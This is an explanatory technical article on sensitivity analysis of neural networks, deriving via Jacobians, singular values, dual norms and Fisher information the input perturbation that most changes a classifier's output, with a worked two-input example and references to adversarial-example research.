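# Finding the input direction to which a neural network is most sensitive

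## The problem and the mathematics it needs

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a system's output responds to small changes in its inputs or settings. For a trained neural network, we can ask which change to a particular input, among all changes up to a given small size, alters the output most. If the network classifies photographs, the input is a list of pixel values and the output is a list of scores, one per class. The answer is then a faint pattern that shifts the scores more than any other pattern of the same strength. An engineer might use that pattern to learn the worst effect sensor noise could have, and a security researcher might use it to build an image that fools the classifier.

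One way to look for the input direction to which a network is most sensitive is to repeatedly add a small random change to the input, run the network, and record how far the output moves. The alternative is to use derivatives. Close to any one input, a trained network usually behaves almost like a linear map, meaning multiplication by a fixed matrix, whose entries are the network's derivatives at that input. Linear algebra gives the direction that this matrix stretches most, with no need for trials. The result applies to the network only as far as the network stays close to its linear approximation.

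### A network small enough to work by hand

Two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs are enough to illustrate the definitions. The hidden units compute

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)  and  h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2),

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The outputs are

y1 = 2·h1 + h2  and  y2 = h1 − h2 + 1,

so the output weights have rows (2, 1) and (1, −1) and the output bias is (0, 1). At the input x = (1, 0.5) the hidden values are 1.5 and 0.5, and the outputs are 3.5 and 2.0.

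These outputs are logits, the raw scores a classifier produces before a final step turns them into probabilities. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, here class 1. The margin is the largest logit minus the second largest, here 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5. An input with a margin of zero lies on the decision boundary, which *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines as the set of inputs at which the difference between two logits is zero.

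A perturbation d is a small vector added to the input, and a norm measures its size. The usual norms are the lp norms, which are computed by raising the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adding the results, and taking the p-th root. For d = (−0.03, 0.04), the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, 0.07; the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, 0.05; and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute entry, 0.04. The choice of norm hardly matters in two dimensions but matters a great deal for an image. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, which has 150,528 input values, changing every value by 0.01 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.01, an l2 norm of about 3.9 and an l1 norm of about 1,505.

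An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong because of a small, deliberately chosen perturbation. Depending on the definition, the new prediction must differ from the old prediction, the true class of the perturbed input, or the true class of the original. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) points out that these definitions nearly coincide for an accurate classifier and a small perturbation, since the original prediction is usually right and the true class does not change. Comparing the new prediction with the old one is the convenient test because it doesn't require knowing the true class. In the two-input example, lowering x1 from 1 to 0.4 gives logits of 1.8 and 1.9, so the prediction flips to class 2. This change is not small, since it is more than half the length of the input.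 Small perturbations can flip a prediction largely because the input has many dimensions.

### The linear approximation and the Jacobian

The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, taken at one input. Row i, column j holds the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. Linearisation is the approximation

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J d.

The linear approximation comes from a Taylor expansion that keeps only the first-order term. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) says that the Jacobian matrix governs the stability of the prediction when perturbations are small enough.

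A network is a chain of layers, and the chain rule turns its Jacobian into a product. Each layer multiplies by a weight matrix W, adds a bias and applies an activation function to each entry. The bias shifts the values without adding any response of its own. The activation multiplies each entry of the incoming change by its own slope at that point, so its effect is a diagonal matrix D of slopes. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, state the result for a network of L layers:

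J = D(L) W(L) ··· D(2) W(2) D(1) W(1).

The weights are the same at every input. The slopes in the D matrices depend on the input, and so J does too.

In the two-input example W(1) has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both hidden units receive positive numbers at x = (1, 0.5), so both have slope 1 and D(1) is the identity matrix. The output layer has no activation function, and D(2) is the identity as well. What remains is W(2) times W(1):

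- first row: 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1) = (3, 1)
- second row: 1·(1, 1) − 1·(1, −1) = (0, 2)

The first logit therefore rises three times as fast as x1. The second logit does not change with x1, because the contributions from the two paths between them cancel.

We can check the result with a small perturbation, d = (−0.03, 0.04). Then J d = (−0.05, 0.08), so the forecast for the outputs is (3.45, 2.08). Running the network at (0.97, 0.54) gives hidden values of 1.51 and 0.43 and outputs of 3.45 and 2.08. The forecast is exact because the network is linear as long as both hidden units stay on, as they do here. For the large step to x1 = 0.4, the forecast is (1.7, 2.0) but the true output is (1.8, 1.9), because the second hidden unit switches off.

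Balda and colleagues qualify the formula in two ways. First, their theorem assumes smooth activation functions, but the ReLU has no derivative at zero, so one has to choose a value there between the slopes on either side. Second, when J d = 0, the linearised output does not change, and any real effect of the perturbation d comes from the higher-order terms that linearisation drops. An image classifier with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 outputs has at least 149,528 independent directions of this kind, because its Jacobian has at most 1,000 independent rows.

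### Singular values and singular vectors

Among the directions that do move the output, some move it much more than others, and the singular value decomposition sorts them. It supplies a set of perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the right singular vectors v1, v2 and so on, and for each a singular value, the factor by which J stretches that vector. Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, who also use the older name "sensitivity matrix" for the Jacobian, write the size of the output change as

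‖J d‖ = √(α1²σ1² + α2²σ2² + ...),

where αk is the component of d along vk and σk is the matching singular value. For a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length the sum is largest when all of d lies along the vector with the largest σ. That vector is the leading right singular vector.

For the two-input example, the singular values are the square roots of 7 + √13 and 7 − √13, or about 3.26 and 1.84. J maps the unit circle to an ellipse whose semi-axes have these lengths. The leading right singular vector is about (0.88, 0.47), and the other is about (−0.47, 0.88). A perturbation of length 0.05 along the leading vector moves the output by 0.163. The test perturbation (−0.03, 0.04) also has length 0.05 but lies almost along the second vector, and moved the output by only 0.094.

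Yet that same test perturbation lowered the margin by 0.13, from 1.5 to 1.37, while the step along the leading singular vector changes it by about 0.11. So the direction that moves the output vector furthest is not the one that lowers the margin most. The "most sensitive direction" is well defined only once we specify which change in the output to measure and which norm fixes the size of the perturbation.

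### Why random trials miss the direction

Random search works well when the network has two inputs, because a few dozen random directions cover the circle densely and one of them will lie close to the best. It works less well as the number of inputs, n, grows.

The gradient of a single output quantity, such as the margin, is the vector of its derivatives with respect to the inputs. Under linearisation, a perturbation of fixed length has an effect proportional to the cosine of its angle with the gradient. For a random direction this cosine averages zero, since positive and negative values are equally likely. With n inputs, the squared components of a random unit vector along n perpendicular axes add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/n. A typical random direction therefore achieves about 1/√n of the greatest possible effect, which is 1/388 for 150,528 inputs. The best of a million random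 directions has a cosine of about 0.0125, so a search using a million runs of the network would achieve only a little over 1% of the greatest possible effect.

The same geometry determines how far the input must move to change the prediction. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance R from the input, then the distance to it along a direction d is R divided by the cosine between d and u. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses this relation to compare starting directions for an attack. When the cosine is 1/√n, the distance is √n times R. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that this scaling holds with high probability for a random direction when the classifier is linear, and extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are flat enough. The flatness condition is demanding for a single random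 direction, because the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side must have a radius of at least 5n times R.

Their theorem also covers a mixed case, in which one picks a random subspace of m dimensions and then looks for the worst perturbation inside it. The required size is then about √(n/m) times the minimum. On four image networks, with 1,000 test images each, the measured sizes were within 10% of this prediction on average, even when m was a hundredth of n. In that case, optimising within the random subspace still finds a perturbation only about ten times the minimum size. The measurements support the formula better for subspaces than for single random directions, where the theorem's constants are looser.

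Rothauge and colleagues tracked how the difference develops inside ResNet-110, an image classifier with 110 layers. They followed random and adversarial perturbations of equal starting size from layer to layer. In the last of the network's three stages, the random perturbations shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply near the end. By then the adversarial perturbations, unlike the random ones, had lined up with the leading singular vector of the final block of layers.

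The sensitive direction can be one of many. Paiton and colleagues searched for the nearest boundary point around each of 100 small colour images, then repeatedly for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to all those already found. For an ordinarily trained network, they found about 50 such directions before the perturbations became visible. Random directions within the subspace these span also tended to meet the boundary at modest distances. But this subspace has under 2% of the input's 3,072 dimensions, and finding it took an optimiser.

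### From control engineering to adversarial examples

The mathematics is much older than its use on classifiers. Porter, in *Minimizing System Sensitivity Through Feedback*, credits Bode with starting the study of system sensitivity. Adelman and Haftka (1991), in *A Discourse on Sensitivity Analysis for Discretely Modeled Structures*, say that its early use mostly involved varying the parameters in models of control systems. Researchers also studied how to calculate sensitivities efficiently. According to IEEE IMS's *John Bandler’s Contributions to Sensitivity Analysis*, Bandler formulated an adjoint theory for microwave circuits in the late 1960s. Adjoint methods work backwards from an output to obtain its derivatives with respect to many quantities at once, as the backward pass of a neural network does.

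Fu and Chen (1993), in *Sensitivity analysis for input vector in multilayer feedforward neural networks*, derived the Jacobian of a network's output with respect to its input and interpreted it as a measure of sensitivity to small input perturbations. They examined how the weights, the sigmoid activation functions and the number of layers and nodes affect this sensitivity. Their aim was to design networks that generalise well and correct errors in their inputs, and they did not consider an attacker.

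In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used an optimiser to search for small perturbations that change a classifier's prediction. They found such perturbations reliably and called the altered images adversarial examples. Other classifiers often misclassified the same images, including classifiers with a different architecture or trained on a different part of the data.

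*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes these failures to the largely linear behavior of deep networks, rather than to the extreme nonlinearity suspected earlier. Suppose a linear score is the sum of n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average absolute size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, each adds ε times the size of its weight, so the score rises by εmn. The l-infinity norm of the perturbation is still ε, however large n becomes. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in the score grows only as √n. For weights of equal size and the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, the aligned perturbation changes the score 28 times as much as a typical random one.

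Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, for which the linear calculation is exact. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of its range. For deep networks, their evidence was that the same calculation, which takes little compute, also worked. Training with random noise was nearly useless as a defence, as expected from the geometry. A network trained with random changes to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for one trained without the noise.

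Later researchers also found that sensitivity depends on the input dimension, but they disagree about the cause. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at a Euclidean distance of order ‖x‖/√n, and that a single gradient step finds them. This strongly supports the linear account, but only for untrained networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same images to a range of resolutions and found that the perturbation needed for a fixed success rate fell as resolution rose. They leave open whether the data's geometry or the networks' architecture is responsible. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes the sensitivity to the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. The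 more dimensions this set has, the closer it lies to any starting point.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the most direct evidence that linearity alone does not explain adversarial sensitivity. The experiment blended a known adversarial direction with random ones to produce perturbations of equal length and any chosen alignment with the adversarial direction. Perturbations found by an optimiser did more damage than blends of the same length and alignment. In a linear model, the damage would be equal, so the optimiser must also have used curvature.

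## Choosing the output change and the size limit

The most sensitive direction depends on the output measure and the norm. In the two-input example at x = (1, 0.5), it may be to raise both inputs, to lower the first while raising the second, or to change only the first.

Let ε be the size limit. The task is to maximise some measure of J d over all perturbations d with lp norm at most ε. Because J d is linear in d, doubling ε doubles the largest effect and leaves the best direction unchanged. The gain is the effect per unit of perturbation size.

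### Four measures of the output change

The first candidate is the Euclidean length of the whole output change, ‖J d‖. It weights all outputs equally and needs no label, so it suits a network that predicts several physical quantities. Balda and colleagues use it for regression.

Sometimes only one output matters, such as the alarm score of an anomaly detector. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-like Local Coding Axes*, study networks that predict how strongly a small volume of a person's brain responds to an image. They measure sensitivity as the largest change in that one predicted response.

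For a classifier, the margin is closer to what we usually care about, because the predicted label changes when the margin reaches zero. The fourth candidate is the training loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class.

A single output, the margin and the loss are all scalars, and each has a gradient of the form g = Jᵀu, where the vector u gives the weight on each output. In the example, u is (1, 0) for the first logit and (1, −1) for the margin. For the loss, u is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry of the correct class, here (−0.18, 0.18). Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, also describe the loss as a choice of direction in output space. The length of the output change does not fix a direction, so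 to maximise it we have to search over u as well as d, which is harder.

### The best perturbation for a scalar target

Under linearisation, a perturbation d changes a scalar target by g·d. Hölder's inequality limits this change:

g·d ≤ ‖g‖q ‖d‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The lq norm is the dual of the lp norm, so no perturbation of size ε can raise the target by more than ε‖g‖q. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the l1 and l-infinity norms are duals of each other.

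To find the perturbation that reaches this limit, take p strictly between 1 and infinity. The two sides are equal when every entry of d has the same sign as the matching entry of g and |di|^p is proportional to |gi|^q. Taking the p-th root makes |di| proportional to |gi|^(q/p), and the relation between p and q gives q/p = q − 1. It remains to scale d to size ε. The lp norm of the vector with entries |gi|^(q−1) is ‖g‖q^(q−1), because p(q − 1) = q. Hence

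d = ε · sign(g) |g|^(q−1) / ‖g‖q^(q−1),

with the sign, absolute value and power taken entry by entry. Balda and colleagues and Roth and colleagues both derive this formula. To lower the target instead, reverse the sign of d.

Three cases cover most uses:

- **l2 limit:** q = 2 and d = ε g/‖g‖2, the normalised gradient, with gain ‖g‖2.
- **l-infinity limit:** q = 1, so the power |g|^0 equals 1 and d = ε sign(g), with gain ‖g‖1.
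- **l1 limit:** as q grows, the formula concentrates on the largest entry of |g|. The best perturbation spends all of ε on that one input, and the gain is ‖g‖∞.

Under an l-infinity limit, the best direction depends on the sign of each derivative but not its size, because moving one input by ε doesn't reduce how far the others can move. Even an input with a tiny derivative therefore moves by the full ε. Where a derivative is zero, the corresponding entry of d makes no first-order difference. The second logit in the example has gradient (0, 2), so (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all raise it by 2.

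When the target is the training loss, the l-infinity solution is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

d = ε sign(∇L),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. One backward pass supplies it. Their reason for choosing the l-infinity norm was the precision of digital images. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond when every entry of the perturbation is smaller than that. The method is exact for a two-class linear classifier and approximate for deeper networks, although it often does a lot of damage to them too. With ε = 0.1, it gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15% on preprocessed CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

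For the margin in the two-input example, g = (3, 1) − (0, 2) = (3, −1). The perturbation that lowers the margin fastest is (−0.949, 0.316) under l2, with gain √10 = 3.162. Under l-infinity it is (−1, 1), with gain 4, and under l1 it is (−1, 0), with gain 3. We can't use these gains to rank the norms, because each norm measures size differently. For example, (−1, 1) has size 1 under l-infinity but 1.41 under l2.

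### Margin or training loss

With only two classes, the margin and the cross-entropy give the same direction. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of the loss, which we can rearrange as

∇L = Σ pi (∇zi − ∇zy),

where y is the correct class, zi is the logit of class i, pi is its predicted probability, and the sum runs over the other classes. For the example this is 0.18 · (−3, 1), the margin-lowering direction multiplied by the probability of the rival class.

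That factor can make the gradient vanish when the network is very confident. If we multiply both logits by 100, every prediction stays the same, but the margin becomes 150 and the probability of class 2 falls to about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient is also zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 classifier for which nearly every entry of the loss gradient came out as zero. An attack that followed the gradient failed, so the classifier looked robust. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work far better.

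The margin has no such factor, though an extreme rescaling of the logits could in principle hide its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore propose dividing the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, which cancels any rescaling. They compared the targets on 43 image classifiers trained to resist l-infinity perturbations. On average, the classifiers still classified 54.0% of images correctly after an attack using the cross-entropy, 49.5% using the margin and 48.5% using the rescaled margin. For l2 perturbations, the choice of target made little difference. Since the attack recomputed the gradient over many steps, these figures only indirectly support the margin as a target for a single step.

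With three or more classes, the margin has its own weakness, because its gradient depends only on the rival that currently has the highest logit. Suppose the example had a third logit with value 1.5 and gradient (−5, 1). Class 1 would lead class 2 by 1.5 and class 3 by 2, so the margin would use class 2. But the lead over class 3 has a much steeper gradient, (8, 0). Since the best perturbation lowers a lead at rate ‖g‖q, the perturbation size needed to remove the lead is the lead divided by ‖g‖q. Under l2, this is 1.5/3.162 = 0.474 for class 2 and 2/8 = 0.25 for class 3. As Balda and colleagues describe it, the DeepFool attack picks the rival with the smallest ratio.

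*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang et al., 2023) distinguishes between finding the perturbation of a fixed size that has the greatest effect and finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For a single linear score, the same direction solves both problems. With several rival classes, the solutions can differ. In the three-class example, a perturbation shorter than 0.103 lowers the margin most by aiming at class 2, but the smallest perturbation that changes the label is longer than that and leads to class 3.

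The safe course is to search for a perturbation toward each rival class separately. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, prove that this always finds the best perturbation when the classifier is linear and the set of allowed perturbations is convex. Maximizing the margin loss from a random starting point can end at the wrong rival. They tested both methods on a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. In the cases where some allowed perturbation changed the label, searching toward each rival separately found one every time, while maximizing the margin loss from two random starts found one 96.16% of the time. The margin loss's success rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the two rivals was reachable.

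A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 other classes to compare with the predicted one, so Gowal and colleagues suggest keeping only those with the highest scores. A method that needs less computation, which Balda and colleagues also test, ignores the other classes and lowers the score of the predicted class. In the two-class example, this gives the direction (−0.949, −0.316), which lowers the margin by 2.53 per unit of length instead of 3.162.

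### The largest change of the whole output

The input direction that maximises the length of the output change depends on the norm used to limit the input change. Under an l2 limit, it is the leading right singular vector of J. Because ‖J d‖² = dᵀ(JᵀJ)d, we can compute it by hand as the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue. In the example, J has rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), so JᵀJ has rows (9, 3) and (3, 5). Its eigenvalues solve λ² − 14λ + 36 = 0, which gives λ = 7 ± √13. The larger is 10.606, and its square root is the gain, 3.257. The first row of the eigenvector equation, 9a + 3b = 10.606a, gives b = 0.535a. Scaled to unit length, the direction is (0.882, 0.472). For networks with many inputs, we can use power iteration instead.

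The vector J d is the sum of the columns of J, each multiplied by the matching entry of d. By the triangle inequality, its length is at most the sum of the lengths of these scaled columns. Under an l1 limit of ε, that sum is at most ε times the length of the longest column of J. Changing only that column's input, by ε, reaches this bound. Balda and colleagues point out that the result is a single-pixel attack. In the example, the columns are (3, 0) and (1, 2), with lengths 3 and 2.236, so the best perturbation changes x1 alone.

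An l-infinity limit confines d to a cube. The output length is a convex function of d, so it reaches its maximum over the cube at a corner, where every entry is +ε or −ε. Two inputs give four corners, and opposite corners give the same length, so only two need checking. J maps (1, 1) to (4, 2), which has length 4.472, and (1, −1) to (2, −2), which has length 2.828, so the answer is (1, 1). The 784 pixels of a handwritten digit give about 10²³⁶ corners, too many to check one by one.

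### Which operator norms can be computed

An operator norm of J is the greatest gain from a given input norm to a given output norm. Roth and colleagues list the nine combinations of the three usual norms. The table gives their list and adds the example's values in brackets.

| Limit on the input | Output change in l1 | Output change in l2 | Output change in l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | largest l1 norm of a column (3) | largest l2 norm of a column (3) | largest absolute entry (3) |
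| l2 | NP-hard (4.243) | largest singular value (3.257) | largest l2 norm of a row (3.162) |
| l-infinity | NP-hard (6) | NP-hard (4.472) | largest l1 norm of a row (4) |

The last column follows from the dual-norm formula. The l-infinity norm of the output change is the largest change in any single output, so we can solve the scalar problem for each row of J and keep the solution that gives the largest change.

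NP-hard means that an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the matrix would also solve a large family of problems for which no such algorithm is known. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞*, show this for the norm from l-infinity to l2 using the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The network is represented by a matrix with one row per edge, containing +1 for one endpoint, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere. A split is represented by a vector x with +1 for points in one group and −1 for the rest. Multiplying a row by x gives ±2 if the edge crosses between the groups and 0 if it does not, so the squared length of the matrix times x is four times the number of crossing edges. Finding the longest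 output over the corners of the cube therefore solves maximum cut.

Approximating this norm very closely is also NP-hard. For l-infinity to l2, the error tolerance in Hendrickx and Olshevsky's theorem is just under 0.76%. The norm from l2 to l1 is equally hard, because it equals the norm of the transposed matrix from l-infinity to l2. Hendrickx and Olshevsky credit Rohn with proving that l-infinity to l1 is hard, and Steinberg with proving hardness whenever the input exponent exceeds the output exponent.

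A rougher approximation, to within a constant factor, is possible when the input exponent is at least the output exponent and 2 lies between them or equals one of them (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and Guruswami, *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms*, 2018). All three NP-hard entries in the table meet this condition. According to *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* (2025), the factor is at most Grothendieck's constant, which is below 1.79. Balda and colleagues warn that the usual method, semidefinite programming, becomes slow when the input has many dimensions. Iterative methods need less computation, but *Estimating the matrix p→q norm* (2023) notes that the one Boyd proposed in 1974 has no rigorous guarantee for general matrices.

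These results describe the worst case, so a particular Jacobian may be easy. The example Jacobian has no negative entries, so raising every input raises every output, and (1, 1) must be the best corner. *Approximating q→p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) gives a fast approximation algorithm for such matrices. The Jacobian of a trained image classifier normally has entries of both signs, so the input signs that most change one output can reduce the change in another.

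### The largest output change and the likeliest change of label

In the example, the output-length direction under l2 is (0.882, 0.472) and the margin-lowering direction is (−0.949, 0.316). The cosine of the angle between them is about 0.69 in absolute value, so even with its sign chosen to lower the margin, the output-length direction lowers it at only 69% of the greatest possible rate, or 2.17 per unit of length. It moves both logits in the same direction, by 3.12 and 0.94, and the shared part of the change doesn't affect which is larger. Under l-infinity, the two directions are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are perpendicular.

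Under the linear forecast, the label changes at a distance of 0.474 along the margin-lowering direction and 0.69 along the reversed output-length direction. In the real network, the margin-lowering direction does lower the margin most for steps up to 0.39. Beyond that, the second hidden unit switches off, the margin falls more slowly, and the label changes only at 0.79. Along the reversed output-length direction, both units stay on and the label changes at 0.69, as forecast. The first-order ranking of directions is therefore reliable for small steps but may not hold all the way to the boundary.

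In image networks, too, a larger change in a layer's output does not guarantee more label changes. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one perturbation that would change the predicted labels of many images at once. They used 64 images to find the l-infinity perturbation that most changed a chosen hidden layer, then tested it on 50,000 images. In the network VGG-19, the perturbation for an early layer had a gain of 785 and changed 60% of the labels. The perturbation for a later layer had a gain of 3,064 but changed only 52%, although gains are not strictly comparable between layers of different size and scale. Even for a single layer, the share of changed labels depended on the norm used to measure the layer's change, and it peaked at roughly the l5 norm.

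Roth and colleagues found closer agreement in a seven-layer image classifier, where perturbations from an iterative attack lined up strongly with the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian. They computed this Jacobian for the last hidden layer rather than the logits. The output-length direction can therefore be a useful guide to what changes the label, but the margin is the better target for a classifier, tested separately for each plausible rival label. Output length suits cases where every output matters or there is no label.

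### Trying both signs

The perturbations d and −d produce linearised output changes of equal length, since J(−d) = −J d. A singular vector is defined only up to sign, so a software library may return either vector. In the example, a step along (0.882, 0.472) raises the margin, while the opposite step moves the input towards the decision boundary.

The effects of d and −d also differ in size once curvature matters. Reversing d changes the sign of the first-order term in a Taylor expansion but not the second-order term, so the second-order term adds to one perturbation's effect and subtracts from the other's. Running the network on both x + d and x − d shows which effect is larger, and that perturbation is the one to keep. McNeal and Ratan Murty did the equivalent with their iterative attack. For each image, they searched for one perturbation that raised the predicted brain response and another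 that lowered it, then kept the one that caused the larger change. When the aim is to lower a margin or raise a loss, the gradient already determines the sign.

### Input scaling and valid ranges

A norm combines changes in different inputs as if their units were comparable. Suppose we record the second input in units ten times as large, so that its value is 0.05 instead of 0.5. The network computes the same function, but its derivatives with respect to that input are ten times as large, and the margin gradient becomes (3, −10). The l2 direction that lowers the margin changes from (−0.949, 0.316) to (−0.287, 0.958), so it now acts mainly on the second input instead of the first. The sign vector is still (−1, 1), but it now moves the second input ten times as far in the original units.

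Some scaling is always present, so the analyst should choose it deliberately. If the inputs are sensor readings, dividing each by its typical error makes a unit step equally plausible for all of them. Rescaling the outputs can also change which input direction produces the longest output change.

A value of ε also can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the input. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 for handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, arguing that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink. They used 0.1 for CIFAR-10 images, which had a standard deviation of about 0.5 after preprocessing. Their third value, 0.007, matched the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network converted the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, that bit would be 0.0039.

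Many inputs also have a valid range, and the best perturbation may push the input outside it. If both inputs in the example must lie between 0 and 1, then x1 = 1 is already at its upper limit. This rules out the l-infinity answer (1, 1) and leaves (−1, −1), which was equally good without the range limit.

For a scalar target under an l-infinity limit, clipping the sign vector to the valid input range gives the exact linear optimum. Each input moves by ε in the direction given by the sign vector, or stops at the edge of its range. Under an l2 limit, clipping the solution makes the perturbation shorter than the limit allows. In the optimum, some inputs are at the edge of their range and the others move further, in proportion to their derivatives. Liang and colleagues point out that a common shortcut for l2, projecting onto the valid range and then onto the ball of allowed perturbations, guarantees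 a valid point but not necessarily the best one.

The range of allowed pixel values matters most under l1. The unrestricted solution puts the whole budget on one pixel value, but a value between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1, and a common l1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives the correct solution, which moves each input to the edge of its range, starting with the one whose derivative is largest in magnitude, until the budget runs out. For pixel values drawn uniformly at random, Croce and Hein calculate that a budget of ε changes more than 2ε values on average, or over 24 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image when ε is 12.

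The linearised boundary can lie entirely outside the valid range. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) handles this case by moving to the corner of the valid range closest to the boundary.

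## Measuring the change in predicted probabilities

Moving the two-input example from (1, 0.5) to (1.1, 0.8) raises both logits by 0.6, to 4.1 and 2.6. The output vector has moved a distance of 0.85, yet the predicted probabilities have not changed. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, computes

pi = exp(zi) / Σ exp(zk),

so adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Someone who acts on the probabilities, such as a doctor reading a predicted chance of disease, has no reason to care about such a shift. The same change in the margin can also matter more or less. Raising it from 0 to 1 takes the leading class of two from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 10 to 11 changes almost nothing. The length of the logit change misses both effects.

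### From a divergence to a matrix

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is the prediction at x and p′ the prediction at x + d, it is

KL = Σ pi log(pi / p′i).

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It covers all the classes and needs no label.

Because the divergence is zero at d = 0 and never negative, it has a minimum there, so its first-order term must vanish. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, confirm this by expanding log p′i in powers of d. The first-order term is −d · Σ pi ∇log pi. Each pi ∇log pi equals ∇pi, and these gradients add up to the gradient of Σ pi, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The second-order term contains ∇²log pi, which equals ∇²pi/pi minus the product ∇log pi (∇log pi)ᵀ. Multiplied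 by pi and summed, the ∇²pi cancel for the same reason as before. What remains is

KL ≈ ½ dᵀG d, where G = Σ pi ∇log pi (∇log pi)ᵀ.

G is the Fisher information matrix of the prediction, with derivatives taken with respect to the input. The Fisher information metric treats √(dᵀG d) as the length of d, so that a perturbation counts as long if it changes the probabilities a lot. For a softmax output, ∇log pi is the gradient of logit i minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. Substituting this gives

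G = JᵀF J, where F = diag(p) − p pᵀ

is the Fisher information of the softmax output with respect to the logits. Zhang and colleagues describe G as second-order curvature information, but the curvature is that of the divergence. The network's own second derivatives dropped out of the derivation, so J and p determine G completely.

We find the worst perturbation under an l2 limit by maximising dᵀG d with the length of d fixed at ε. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives G d = λd, so d must be an eigenvector of G, and dᵀG d equals λε². The worst perturbation is therefore along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and it causes a divergence of about ½λε². Doubling ε quadruples this divergence, whereas it doubles the change in a logit or a margin.

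In the two-input example, the probabilities are 0.818 and 0.182. F has rows 0.149·(1, −1) and 0.149·(−1, 1), where 0.149 is the product of the probabilities, so G = 0.149 g gᵀ, where g = (3, −1) is the margin gradient. Since g·g = 10, the top eigenvalue is 1.49. Its eigenvector, with the sign that lowers the margin, is (−0.949, 0.316), which is the margin-lowering direction found earlier. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (Sengupta and Anastasio, 2026) derives the same result for any softmax classifier with two classes. The output-length direction causes only 47% as much divergence as the margin-lowering direction.

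For a step of length 0.05, the predicted divergence is 0.00186. The actual divergence is 0.00193 if the step lowers the margin and 0.00180 if the step raises it. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so we have to try both signs here too.

With three or more classes, the direction can differ from the margin direction. In the earlier variant of the example, the third logit is 1.5 and has gradient (−5, 1). The margin involves only class 2, the closest rival by score, but under linearisation the nearest boundary is with class 3, in direction (−1, 0). The top eigenvector of G, with its sign chosen to lower the first logit, is (−0.999, 0.046). This is almost the same as the direction to the class 3 boundary, and we did not have to choose a rival class to find it.

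### How few directions matter

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so F maps the vector of all ones to zero. With K classes, F therefore has rank at most K − 1, and so does G. In a ten-class image classifier with 150,528 inputs, at most nine independent directions change the probabilities to leading order.

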